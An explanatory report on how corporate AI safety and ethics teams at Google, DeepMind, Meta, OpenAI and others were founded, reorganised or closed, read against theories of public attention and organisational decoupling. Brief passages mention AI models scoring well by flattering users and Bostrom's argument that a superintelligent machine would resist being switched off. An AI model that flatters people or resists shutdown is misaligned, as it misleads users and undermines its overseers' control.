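# Public attention and the rise and fall of corporate AI safety teams, 2014 to 2026

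## What corporate safety teams do and how public attention is measured

A corporate AI safety team is a unit inside a technology company whose stated job is to find, study or reduce harm from the company's own AI systems. Google and its laboratory DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta (the owner of Facebook), Twitter, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) have all had such teams, and since the mid-2010s they have founded, renamed, moved and closed many of them. Critics suspect that companies build safety teams because the public is watching and drop them when it stops. Testing this is largely a matter of comparing dates, which requires first deciding what counts as the end of a team and as public attention.

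### The kinds of team

Responsible-AI teams, which some companies call ethics teams, deal mainly with bias, fairness, transparency and the social effects of products. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) lists fairness toolkits among the things that staff in this field build. A typical toolkit is software that splits a model's decisions by group and compares the error rates. Suppose a program that screens loan applications rejects 4 percent of creditworthy men and 9 percent of creditworthy women. The toolkit shows the gap, and the team reports it to the engineers.

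Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. In a typical task, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and researchers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. The researchers use the second model's scores to train the first, then look for answers that score well for a bad reason, such as flattering the user.

Catastrophic-risk teams work on risks of mass harm, such as biological attacks, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. Much of this work is evaluations, or tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Before a release, staff might ask the model a few hundred questions about handling pathogens, compare its score with that of trained biologists, and report whether the result crosses a danger threshold in the company's written policy. At OpenAI, a team called Preparedness was responsible for this work.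 It also designed ways to contain the risks it found, according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), from the technology news site TNW.

Policy and compliance teams turn laws and company rules into procedures. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for some systems, so these teams have to compile it, update it when the model changes and respond to the regulator.

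These teams do different kinds of work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found that the AI ethics field has long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while the AI safety field mostly tries to anticipate risks from future AI capabilities. A company could therefore close a responsible-AI team and found a catastrophic-risk team in the same year, and a headcount of "safety staff" would not show the change.

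A company can assign a team safety work without granting it launch authority, the formal power to delay or block a release. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, points out that a team without the power to challenge development decisions may end up only advising. He adds that engineering, legal, policy, security and product staff often hold overlapping parts of the same responsibility, which makes it hard to tell who failed when something goes wrong. This overlap also makes it hard for outsiders to identify a safety team's boundaries.

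### What "disbanded" can mean

Headlines use the same word for at least five different changes to a safety team. Suppose a company has a team of ten people who test a chatbot for dangerous answers. It may lay off all ten, and then the testing probably stops. It may dissolve the team and give the ten other jobs, in which case the testing continues only if someone's new job includes it. It may relocate the team, say from the research division to the product division, where the ten run the same tests for a different boss. It may embed them in its product or research teams, which keeps the testing close to the engineering, but perhaps nobody sees all the results. Or it may change only the team's name.

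In August 2026, OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. A spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Nobody disputed that senior staff inside existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. This is close to embedding, though OpenAI added that its research leaders in these areas all report to its head of safety, so some central reporting line remained. According to TNW, a central team can end up filing warnings without anyone acting on them, but dividing the team leaves no single group with the whole picture.

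Political scientists had the same difficulty with government offices. In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) sorted what happens to a public body after it is founded into maintenance (it continues with the same task), termination (the government abolishes it without a replacement) and succession (one or more new bodies take over similar problems). They warned that a government can move an office without changing its work, or the reverse. Their example was the US Army Corps of Engineers, which greatly changed its approach to environmental questions while its structure stayed much the same. Still, they thought that a move has effects even if nothing else changes, because the office now gets its ideas and instructions from somewhere else. For the same reason, moving a safety team within a company has effects even when all its members stay.

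### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of how public concern comes and goes is by the economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*. Writing about the American environmental movement, he argued that the public's sense of crisis follows a cycle of rising interest and then boredom more closely than it follows real conditions. The cycle has five stages, which vary in length but almost always come in this order:

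1. In the pre-problem stage the harm exists and some experts are already alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be when people do notice.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follow, often after some dramatic event. People are frightened and also confident that society can fix the problem soon.
3. People then realise the cost of significant progress. A solution would take a great deal of money, and part of the problem turns out to come from arrangements that benefit millions, as smog comes from cars.
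4. Intense interest gradually declines. Some people lose heart, some push the thought away because it threatens them, and others get bored. By now another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue lives on in a kind of limbo, with occasional revivals.

Downs's account of the last stage conflicts with the critics' suspicion. He held that institutions founded while interest was high "almost always persist" and often continue to have some effect with less funding. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for the US government's War on Poverty, but Congress replaced the office within a few years, and its successor closed in 1981.

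Peters and Hogwood tested the idea more widely by coding 2,071 foundings, replacements and closures of US federal bodies between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Five areas peaked in the middle of the period and were markedly more active afterwards than before, by an average of 66 percent, which is consistent with Downs. Peters and Hogwood also compared the peaks with answers to 79 Gallup polls. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve areas, and a decade later in four more. New foundings alone matched public concern less closely, peaking before it in three areas.

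Two things limit how far this applies to companies. A decade is far too coarse a unit for a firm that can found and close a team within eighteen months. Downs's "almost always" also relies on the protection of a statute and a budget, which a federal bureau has, while a corporate team may have only an executive's approval.

Harm from AI also may not be the sort of issue Downs had in mind. He wrote that the issues that go through the cycle tend to hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and have no lasting excitement. Biased software fits this description quite well, but catastrophe fits it badly, since nearly everyone would be a victim and each new model may make the issue exciting again. Concern about the work of responsible-AI teams could therefore fade as Downs described, while concern about the work of catastrophic-risk teams keeps coming back.

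### Decoupling

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) examined how organisations respond to the public attention that Downs described. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they argue that organisations adopt many offices and programmes because society has come to regard them as proper, whether or not they improve the work. They give safety as one example. As the issue takes hold in laws, union ideologies and public opinion, organisations add safety programmes and hire safety professionals. Doing so brings them legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival.

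Such programmes often get in the way of efficient work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations commonly keep them for show while daily work carries on regardless, because refusing them would hurt the organisation's reputation and following them to the letter would reduce its output. They called the resulting gap between formal structure and practice "decoupling". In their account, organisations maintain the gap by keeping goals vague, treating inspection as a formality, and having managers leave the work to professionals without looking closely. Hospitals, for example, treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates.

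This can all happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that people inside such programmes usually act in good faith and try hard behind the scenes to make things work. A safety team can be full of committed researchers and still be decoupled from the release schedule.

Ali and colleagues applied the idea to AI ethics and distinguished two forms of it. In the first, a company has a policy that its staff do not carry out. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), raises this possibility for AI safety policies. In the second, staff carry out the policy faithfully but it makes little difference to the outcome, as when a team tests every model but the results never change a release. An outsider can sometimes detect the first form by asking for the test reports, but the second is much harder to detect because the reports exist.

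Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" for oversight that stays formally in place while competition gradually reduces its influence. He distinguishes it from "ethics washing", in which a company adopts the language of ethics chiefly for its image. His paper compares only four companies (Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft), using governance documents, public statements and reports, so it doesn't establish how common the process is across the industry. But it does show that any list of closures may omit teams that have lost their influence this way.

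### Three explanations and the dates they imply

If safety teams are mainly a show for outsiders, then ethics is what *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, calls "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". In that case, companies would likely found teams soon after public attention rises and cut them once it falls, and several would do so at about the same time because they face the same public. *Organizational Susceptibility to Institutional Complexity* (Chandler, 2014), a study of why firms appointed ethics and compliance officers, describes outside pressure as coming in waves around particular events. Some of those events affect many firms and others only one, so a scandal confined to one company would likely lead only that company to found a team.

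Safety teams may instead be working parts of product development, like quality control in a factory. If so, changes to them should follow the product calendar and depend little on headlines. A company would found a team when a new kind of model nears release and enlarge it as releases multiply. It would dissolve or embed the team when it cancels the product, reorganises its engineers or decides that the work has become routine.

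The remaining view is that a team is the project of a particular leader, who wanted it, found the money and protected it. If so, the team should appear soon after that leader arrives or gains power and falter soon after the leader leaves, and the timing should differ from company to company. Older research on corporate ethics programmes found that leaders have a real but ambiguous role. In *Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance* (1999), Weaver, Treviño and Cochran found that outside pressure tends to go with programmes that a firm can easily decouple from its everyday work, whereas top managers' commitment can go with either decoupled or integrated programmes. Their companion paper, *Corporate Ethics Programs as Control Systems*, linked a programme's scope mainly to the firm's environment, and its orientation towards compliance or values mainly to management's commitment.

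| If teams are... | Foundings should follow... | Closures should follow... | Awkward evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a show for outsiders | a rise in attention, at several companies together | a fall in attention | a closure while attention is at its height |
| working parts of product development | the approach of a new product or model | a cancelled product or a general reorganisation | a closure just before a major release, with nobody taking over the tests |
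| projects of particular leaders | a leader's arrival or promotion | that leader's departure | a team that outlives its founder unchanged |

Real dates will rarely fit only one row. A company may found a team under public pressure and keep it because a powerful executive likes it. The launch of a popular chatbot raises public attention and creates testing work in the same week, so a team founded a month later supports both accounts equally. Departures can also be hard to classify. If a leader resigns because the company has already deprived the team of resources, the resignation is a symptom of the team's decline, and only the order of events inside the company can show that.

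Closures would tend to follow foundings even if executives ignored public attention, which further weakens the explanation that companies set up safety teams for show. Peters and Hogwood gave four reasons why replacements and closures follow a burst of new government offices. The problem may go away, the government may have made mistakes in its haste, it may be unable to develop a policy without replacing the body that runs it, or its priorities may change. Only the last looks much like abandonment. A wave of closures two years after a wave of foundings is therefore weak evidence that the teams were for show, unless the closures track the fall in attention more closely than they track the teams' ages.

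Meyer and Rowan's theory also complicates the prediction. The expectations it describes come from laws, professions and settled opinion, which can last years longer than news coverage. A team kept purely for appearances might therefore survive a drop in coverage as long as customers, courts or regulators still expected the company to have one.

### Measuring attention

An attention wave is a period of months when news, search or legislative interest in AI harm is well above its earlier level. The usual ways to detect one all have flaws.

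The simplest way to measure public attention is to count news articles. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) draws on political science to distinguish an issue's visibility, measured by the intensity of coverage, from its resonance, which is how relevant the public finds it. An article count captures only visibility, and it doesn't separate alarm from excitement. Research reviewed in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that coverage of generative AI (systems that produce text or images) spikes with technical breakthroughs as well as with policy debates, so coverage of a successful product launch can be mistaken for growing concern. Counting only articles that contain words such as "risk" or "bias" helps, though the result then depends partly on which words are chosen.

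Web searches come closer to what ordinary people do unprompted. Google Trends, the usual source, reports them on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the peak for the chosen period and place. The scale does not show the absolute number of searches. It also does not show why people searched, since a student looking for help with an essay and a parent worried about a chatbot may type the same words.

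Legislative hearings and bills show whether politicians think an issue is worth their time, but procedure also affects how many there are. *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, which compares Gallup polls with the output of American national institutions, starts from the theory that this output reflects public priorities less clearly where institutional friction is high. A low count of bills may therefore reflect a crowded calendar rather than a lack of public concern.

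Polls measure public attention by asking people directly. Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country has the advantage of decades of answers, but Peters and Hogwood noted that war and the economy tend to crowd out lesser issues that people do care about. Between 1942 and 1945, Gallup often had to ask about the most important problem "other than winning the war".

These measures also change at different speeds. News coverage can double overnight and fall back within weeks, while a bill on the same subject may take a year to reach a hearing. If a company closes a safety team after coverage falls but before the hearing, the closure comes after the peak in attention measured by news coverage but before the peak measured by legislative activity.

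## 2014 to 2019: the first ethics and safety teams

### DeepMind's ethics board

On 26 January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory whose founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could match people at any intellectual task. As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology. Neither company confirmed that the board existed when they announced the sale. According to The Guardian, the public learned of it through a leak to a news site. The newspaper spent the next three years asking who sat on the board.

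Public pressure seems to have played little part in this. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told the newspaper that as far as he knew, Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board. Tallinn had not been privy to the negotiations, but if he was right, the founders wanted the board enough to accept less money for it.

The founders then said very little about the board. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told reporters that it had convened and that its discussions were confidential. He said its main purpose so far was to educate its members. A year later a spokesperson added that experts from outside AI needed time to learn the field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence, saying that a board for long-term questions should do its work well rather than quickly.

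In March 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* that the board had a legal basis. A person familiar with the sale told him that the two companies had signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, giving the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology whenever the laboratory created it. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the contract. On this account the board's power went further than launch authority because it covered control of the technology itself, but the board could not use that power until AGI existed. A board that included the founders also looks more like a way to limit Google's control than a check on DeepMind.

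In April 2021 Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended talks in which DeepMind's managers had sought more independence through, for example, a partial spin-out or a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. Singh (2021), summarising a Wall Street Journal report in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, wrote that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. DeepMind also gained an Institutional Review Committee. According to Schuett, in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, it oversaw the company's human rights policy and played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. As far as outsiders know, the 2014 board never dealt with a release.

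### Concern about advanced AI, 2014 to 2016

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out a few months after the sale. He argued that a machine far more capable than people could destroy humanity by pursuing some simple goal and nothing else. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off, so the machine could do this without malice. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, including DeepMind's founders, and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. That December Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory to develop AI for the benefit of humanity.

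DeepMind's safety board may have helped create its rival OpenAI. Hassabis had hoped to manage the risks by gathering the best AI developers in a single team. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, describes a gathering at Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The reviewer identifies it as a meeting of the safety board. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended as guests and heard DeepMind's plans. Both then backed OpenAI, and Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him. The episode would have given DeepMind a practical reason to keep outsiders away from its board, besides any wish to avoid scrutiny.

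In Downs's terms, this period was close to the pre-problem stage: some experts were alarmed, but most of the public was not yet interested. Companies responded mainly with research, including a technical safety group at DeepMind, and with joint declarations. According to *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 as a non-profit to shape good practice across the industry. A year later, Quartz complained in *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* that the partnership had done little since May 2017 besides retweet its own board members.

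### DeepMind's health panel and Ethics & Society

DeepMind's next ethics body was public and grew out of a product. In February 2016 the company opened a health division under co-founder Mustafa Suleyman to build Streams, an app that would warn doctors when a hospital patient was getting worse. Streams needed patient records, so Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel of nine experts, who were unpaid and free to speak in public. They planned to meet four times a year and issue an annual statement. Two months later New Scientist revealed how much patient data the company was receiving, and the British information commissioner later found that a partner hospital had broken the law in handling it.

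The panel's members disagreed about its value. Mike Bracken left in December 2017 because, according to Hodson's sources, he thought it was more window-dressing than oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it did not recall this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, replied that the panel offered "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, since members had no duty of confidentiality to the company.

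In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the whole division into its new Google Health unit, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. The panel lost the division it was there to watch. A corporate reorganisation can explain the change, but fading attention cannot, because criticism of technology companies was intense at the time.

By then DeepMind also had a research unit, Ethics & Society, launched on 3 October 2017. The launch came in a different political climate, after Russian operatives had used Facebook and other platforms to influence the 2016 US presidential election and while Congress was preparing to question the companies' lawyers in public. IndustryWeek's *Alphabet's DeepMind Forms Ethics Unit for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) described the unit as the technology sector's latest effort to calm fears of AI escaping human control.

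Legassick and Harding (2017) described a broader purpose for the unit in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*. It would help technologists put ethics into practice and help society "anticipate and direct" the effects of AI. Their examples of good work in the field included Julia Angwin's study of racism in criminal justice algorithms. The unit started with eight full-time researchers and six outside fellows. DeepMind planned to expand it to 25 full-time staff within a year and promised to publish all of the unit's research.

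Quartz pointed out that nothing in the plans for Ethics & Society suggested the unit would examine DeepMind's own work. It was also separate from the secret ethics board, which Suleyman said was concerned with AGI. So the unit was free to publish but had no evident role in deciding what DeepMind built or released.

The end of DeepMind Ethics & Society is hard to date. Civic Tech Field Guide's *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), a directory entry, marks the project as "put to rest" but gives no date or reason and lists the wrong founding year. Staff biographies suggest that at least some of the work continued. The Social Science Research Council's *William Isaac* places Isaac, a political scientist, on DeepMind's "Ethics and Society Team", while GovAI's *William Isaac* lists him as Head of Ethics Research at Google DeepMind. That looks more like a change of name or a merger into another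 group than a mass dismissal, though one person's career is weak evidence. Suleyman, who had spoken for the unit at its launch, went on leave in August 2019 and moved to Google that December. Without a date for the unit's end, it is unclear whether his departure was related.

### Project Maven and Google's AI Principles

On 6 March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo reported that Google was supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage. On 17 March the New York Times and the Observer reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before Congress in April.

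Cambridge Analytica drew far more public attention, but Maven had a more direct effect on Google because the pressure came from Google's own staff. More than 3,000 of them had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, by the time the New York Times published it in early April. They asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a clear policy that Google would never build warfare technology. Management replied that the software was for non-offensive uses. In May about a dozen employees resigned in protest. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Pichai published the AI Principles on 7 June.

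The Principles set out seven aims, among them that AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias and be accountable to people. They also listed four things Google would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

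This was less than the staff had asked for. Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Software that labels drone footage might well have passed the test, since its main purpose is arguably to sort images.

Google then built a process to apply the Principles. As the company described it in December 2018, a Responsible Innovation team made the first assessment of a project, senior experts advised on the technology, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases. Google said it had completed more than 100 reviews. It had also decided not to sell general-purpose facial recognition through its cloud service until it had worked through the policy questions. Giving up sales costs money, so this decision is better evidence of influence than the text of the Principles. Google also tried out a mandatory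 technology ethics course, but *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, an outside review, judged that the company was still adopting such measures at quite low rates.

The cause of the Principles is unusually clear. The staff asked for a written policy, and Google published one about two months after their letter became public. Time's *Google AI ethics council scrapped* also traces the Principles to an "employee rebellion". Press coverage mattered because many employees learned the details of Maven from it, but the threat to Google was losing engineers who were hard to replace. Counts of news articles or web searches do not measure this pressure from employees.

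### Facebook and Salesforce

In May 2018, two months after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, Facebook said it had an AI ethics team. The team had built Fairness Flow, a toolkit for testing models for bias. Such a tool takes months to build, so the work probably began before the scandal, although the timing of the announcement fits the view that companies set up these teams to satisfy outsiders. Testing models for bias also would not have stopped Cambridge Analytica, which had misused personal data.

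The sequence at Salesforce, which sells business software, was closer to Google's. In June 2018 more than 650 employees asked the chief executive, Marc Benioff, to reconsider a contract with US Customs and Border Protection, which was then separating migrant families at the border. Benioff kept the contract, but in December the company appointed Paula Goldman as its first Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer, to run a new office on the ethics of its products. The protesters got only this office, not the policy and the end of a contract that protesters at Google got.

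### Nine days of ATEAC

Google's reviewers were all insiders, and on 26 March 2019 the company announced an outside body to complement them, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Kent Walker (2019), Google's president of global affairs, named eight members, including the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the AI researcher Joanna Bryson. The council would meet four times that year to discuss hard cases under the Principles, such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary. Walker did not mention any power for the council to block a product.

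According to Bryson (2019), in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, the council was to spend its whole first meeting, in April, looking for weaknesses in a face recognition policy that Google had drafted internally. She had the impression that the Google staff she spoke to were deeply disturbed by what the technology could do. They told her they had looked for people with a broad range of views who had knowledge the company lacked, and who would criticise bluntly and also listen.

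The council's broad membership caused the trouble. One member, Kay Coles James, was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed LGBT rights legislation. Another, Dyan Gibbens, ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry. MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member* noted that her appointment was contentious so soon after the protest over drone imaging.

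On Saturday 30 March, Acquisti announced that he had declined his place, saying that the council was not "the right forum" for him. On Monday 1 April, a group called Googlers Against Transphobia published a letter demanding James's removal, though The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019) dates the petition's start a day earlier. CNN (2019) reported that the group cited recent posts in which James had attacked the Equality Act, a bill against discrimination based on gender identity and sexual orientation.

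The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* reproduces part of the letter. The employees also argued that the harms of AI follow historical patterns of discrimination, so people from vulnerable communities should be at the centre of decisions about it. On this view, James's appointment was a flaw in the council's design as well as an insult to colleagues. Google had based its selection criteria on the opposite idea, that a council is more useful when its members disagree about a great deal.

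Business Insider counted more than 500 employee signatures at an early stage, and by the end of the week the total was 2,556, according to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022). More than 300 outside experts and advocates also signed. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google told the news site Vox that it was dissolving the council, which had never met. Walker added a note to his original post saying that ATEAC could not work as intended "in the current environment".

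Public attention led to the end of ATEAC, which it had also helped to create. Pressure from staff and the press over Maven had led Google to adopt the Principles, and ATEAC was meant to help apply them. Its end fits one version of the view that safety bodies are for show. A council that a company sets up for its reputation becomes a liability as soon as it brings bad publicity, and closing it is easy if it has no staff and no unfinished work. The case does not fit the simpler version, in which companies drop such bodies once the public looks away. Google's internal review process drew none of this anger and continued. Its members were employees whom the public could not name, which protected the process from similar campaigns and also from outside scrutiny.

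### The charge of "ethics washing"

The phrase "ethics washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", the practice of making a business look kinder to the environment than it is. Academics were using it by 2018, when the technology-policy scholar Ben Wagner put it in the title of an essay. He worried that companies were offering unenforceable ethical commitments as a substitute for regulation. ATEAC brought the charge to a wider audience. When Google closed the council, Meredith Whittaker, then an AI researcher at the company, praised colleagues who had demanded something better than "ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry", as Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019) reported. A few days later the philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied the term to the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, which he had helped to write. He complained that industry representatives had got the firm prohibitions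 removed.

Wagner and Whittaker each criticized something slightly different from decoupling. Wagner objected to ethics taking the place of law, which would be a problem even at a company that kept its promises. Whittaker objected to Google's choice of whom to give a say.

The companies seldom replied to the phrase, but they defended their record. DeepMind told Hodson that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days". Google promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions" and pointed to its reviews. Bryson made a fuller case than either company, arguing that although governments decide what is legal, large technology companies learn of harms first and cannot wait for the law, so their internal policies help protect everyone. On that view, it was a real loss that no outsider would test the face recognition policy.

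Her argument depends on companies keeping such policies when they become expensive. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. It later signed a contract giving the Pentagon its AI "without restrictions against killer robots or mass AI spying", according to a former employee's essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*. The writer had warned managers of this, but they had insisted that Google would not sign. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) describes a "very public fight" between the laboratory and its staff over defence contracts. After a similar fight in 2018, Google had lost a contract and adopted the Principles, but this time it kept the contract.

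## 2020 to 2022: dismissals at Google and closures at Twitter and Meta

### Google's Ethical AI team

Google's Ethical AI team grew out of its employees' interest in bias. Margaret Mitchell, an expert in software that describes images in words, joined the company from Microsoft in 2016 and worked on fairness. The team began in 2017, when two colleagues asked her to manage them, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Alex Hanna, a later member, said the team existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, not because Google felt "particularly magnanimous". Timnit Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018. She was already well known for Gender Shades, a study with Joy Buolamwini of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were nearly perfect on white men but highly inaccurate on Black women.

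The team had about a dozen members and belonged to Google Brain, the company's best-known AI laboratory. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes its main job as research. To change a product, members had to persuade the engineers who built it. When they noticed that Gmail's suggested replies assumed that an engineer was a man, one of them raised it informally with an engineer on the project, and Gmail eventually stopped suggesting gendered pronouns. The team also invented model cards, which Google's cloud division adopted. These are short documents that list where a model works well and where it fails. With the team's help, Google limited its face recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, which left the rest of the market to Microsoft and Amazon. But product teams often had no engineers to spare for safeguards,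 so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself.

The team's public reputation gave it some of the influence it formally lacked. Gebru told Bloomberg that when managers would not listen, the team sometimes published a paper, waited for outsiders to take it up, and then saw things change inside the company. Google benefited from the team's reputation too. It gave Gebru a diversity award in 2019 and showcased Mitchell's work on its blog in January 2020. By then relations inside the company were poor. Since 2018 both women had complained to managers about how the research division treated women and handled allegations of sexual harassment. In 2020 the team wanted to check whether the self-driving system of Waymo, Google's sister company, detected pedestrians of all skin tones equally well, but the plan stalled in months of meetings.

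### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate new text. Two of Google's other responsible-AI teams had attended, but nobody had invited theirs. That month Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, began work on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Mitchell and several others.

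The paper combined earlier findings, with no new experiments, into an argument against building ever larger models. Training them takes a great deal of energy and more text than anyone can check. Text from the internet overrepresents the people who post most and includes plenty of abuse. A model trained on that text repeats the same views, and because it writes fluently, readers may assume that somebody meant what it wrote. The title compares such a model to a parrot that picks its words by probability. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors recommended choosing and documenting training data carefully instead of collecting as much as possible.

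One academic who read the submitted draft called it "middle of the road". But the draft was commercially sensitive because it discussed BERT, a model Google's search engine already used to help interpret queries.

In late November Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google's research division, told Gebru to withdraw the paper, which had already been submitted to a conference, or take the Google authors' names off it by the 27th. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a list of criticisms but had instructions not to send her the document. She wrote a six-page reply. On 1 December she sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave once she had made sure her team was stable. In the second, to a mailing list for women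 in Google Brain, she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nothing came of them. The next day Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing the second email.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces that email and the reply that Jeff Dean, head of Google's research division, sent to staff. Dean wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that Google respected her decision to resign. He said that her team had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru said that Google had fired her, and that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing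 it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment.

The two accounts of the resignation differ less than they seem to. Gebru did offer to leave, but on a later, agreed date, and Google made her departure immediate. Dean's case about the review looks weaker. Several researchers told Bloomberg that Google had enforced the two-week rule unevenly, and missing citations normally lead to a revision, not a withdrawal. The conference accepted the paper, which came out in March 2021 with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

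Simonite could not establish who had decided to block the paper, or why. Some employees thought the paper threatened a profitable technology. Others thought Gebru's team had intruded on the work of responsible-AI teams with closer ties to the products. Gebru had also annoyed managers for two years by criticizing the company's record on diversity. All of these may have contributed, so suppressing a safety finding may not have been the only motive. Still, Gebru's team, which got its influence from publishing, had learned that managers could block a paper without saying who objected to it.

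### Mitchell's firing and the reorganisation

By 4 December, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 others had signed a protest letter, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. Nine Democrats in Congress later wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Two weeks after Gebru's exit, the remaining members of her team asked him for an apology, her reinstatement and Kacholia's removal from their chain of command. In 2018, a letter signed by about twice as many employees as the 2020 protest letter had helped end the Maven contract. This time the staff got a partial apology and a new manager, but Gebru was not reinstated.

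Mitchell used a script to search her work email for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google suspended her in January and fired her on 19 February 2021. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company accused her of removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell wrote that Gebru's firing had traumatised the team and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma", according to Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga*. A person familiar with the matter said that she had sent her correspondence with Gebru about discrimination to outside accounts. Both accounts could be accurate, since emails about discrimination at work may well contain colleagues' private details.

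The day before it fired Mitchell, Google announced a new centre that would combine Ethical AI with its other fairness teams. Its head was Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering who had worked on internet telephony and on keeping Google's sites running. In an interview on the company's blog, *Marian Croak’s vision for responsible AI at Google* (Moghadam, 2021), she described a field in conflict over whose definition of fairness to use and said she wanted a "more diplomatic" conversation. *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) reported that Kacholia would no longer oversee the researchers, which met one of the team's demands. But Croak answered to Dean, who had defended the decision on the paper.

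Google closed its inquiry into Gebru's exit without releasing the findings. According to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021), Google tied part of senior executives' pay to diversity goals and promised a simpler process for publishing research. Dean told staff that the company should have handled the situation "with more sensitivity". He also gave the legal department a permanent role in reviewing sensitive research. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, had already complained that lawyers had edited a paper on language models to play down the problems it reported and remove references to Google's own technology.

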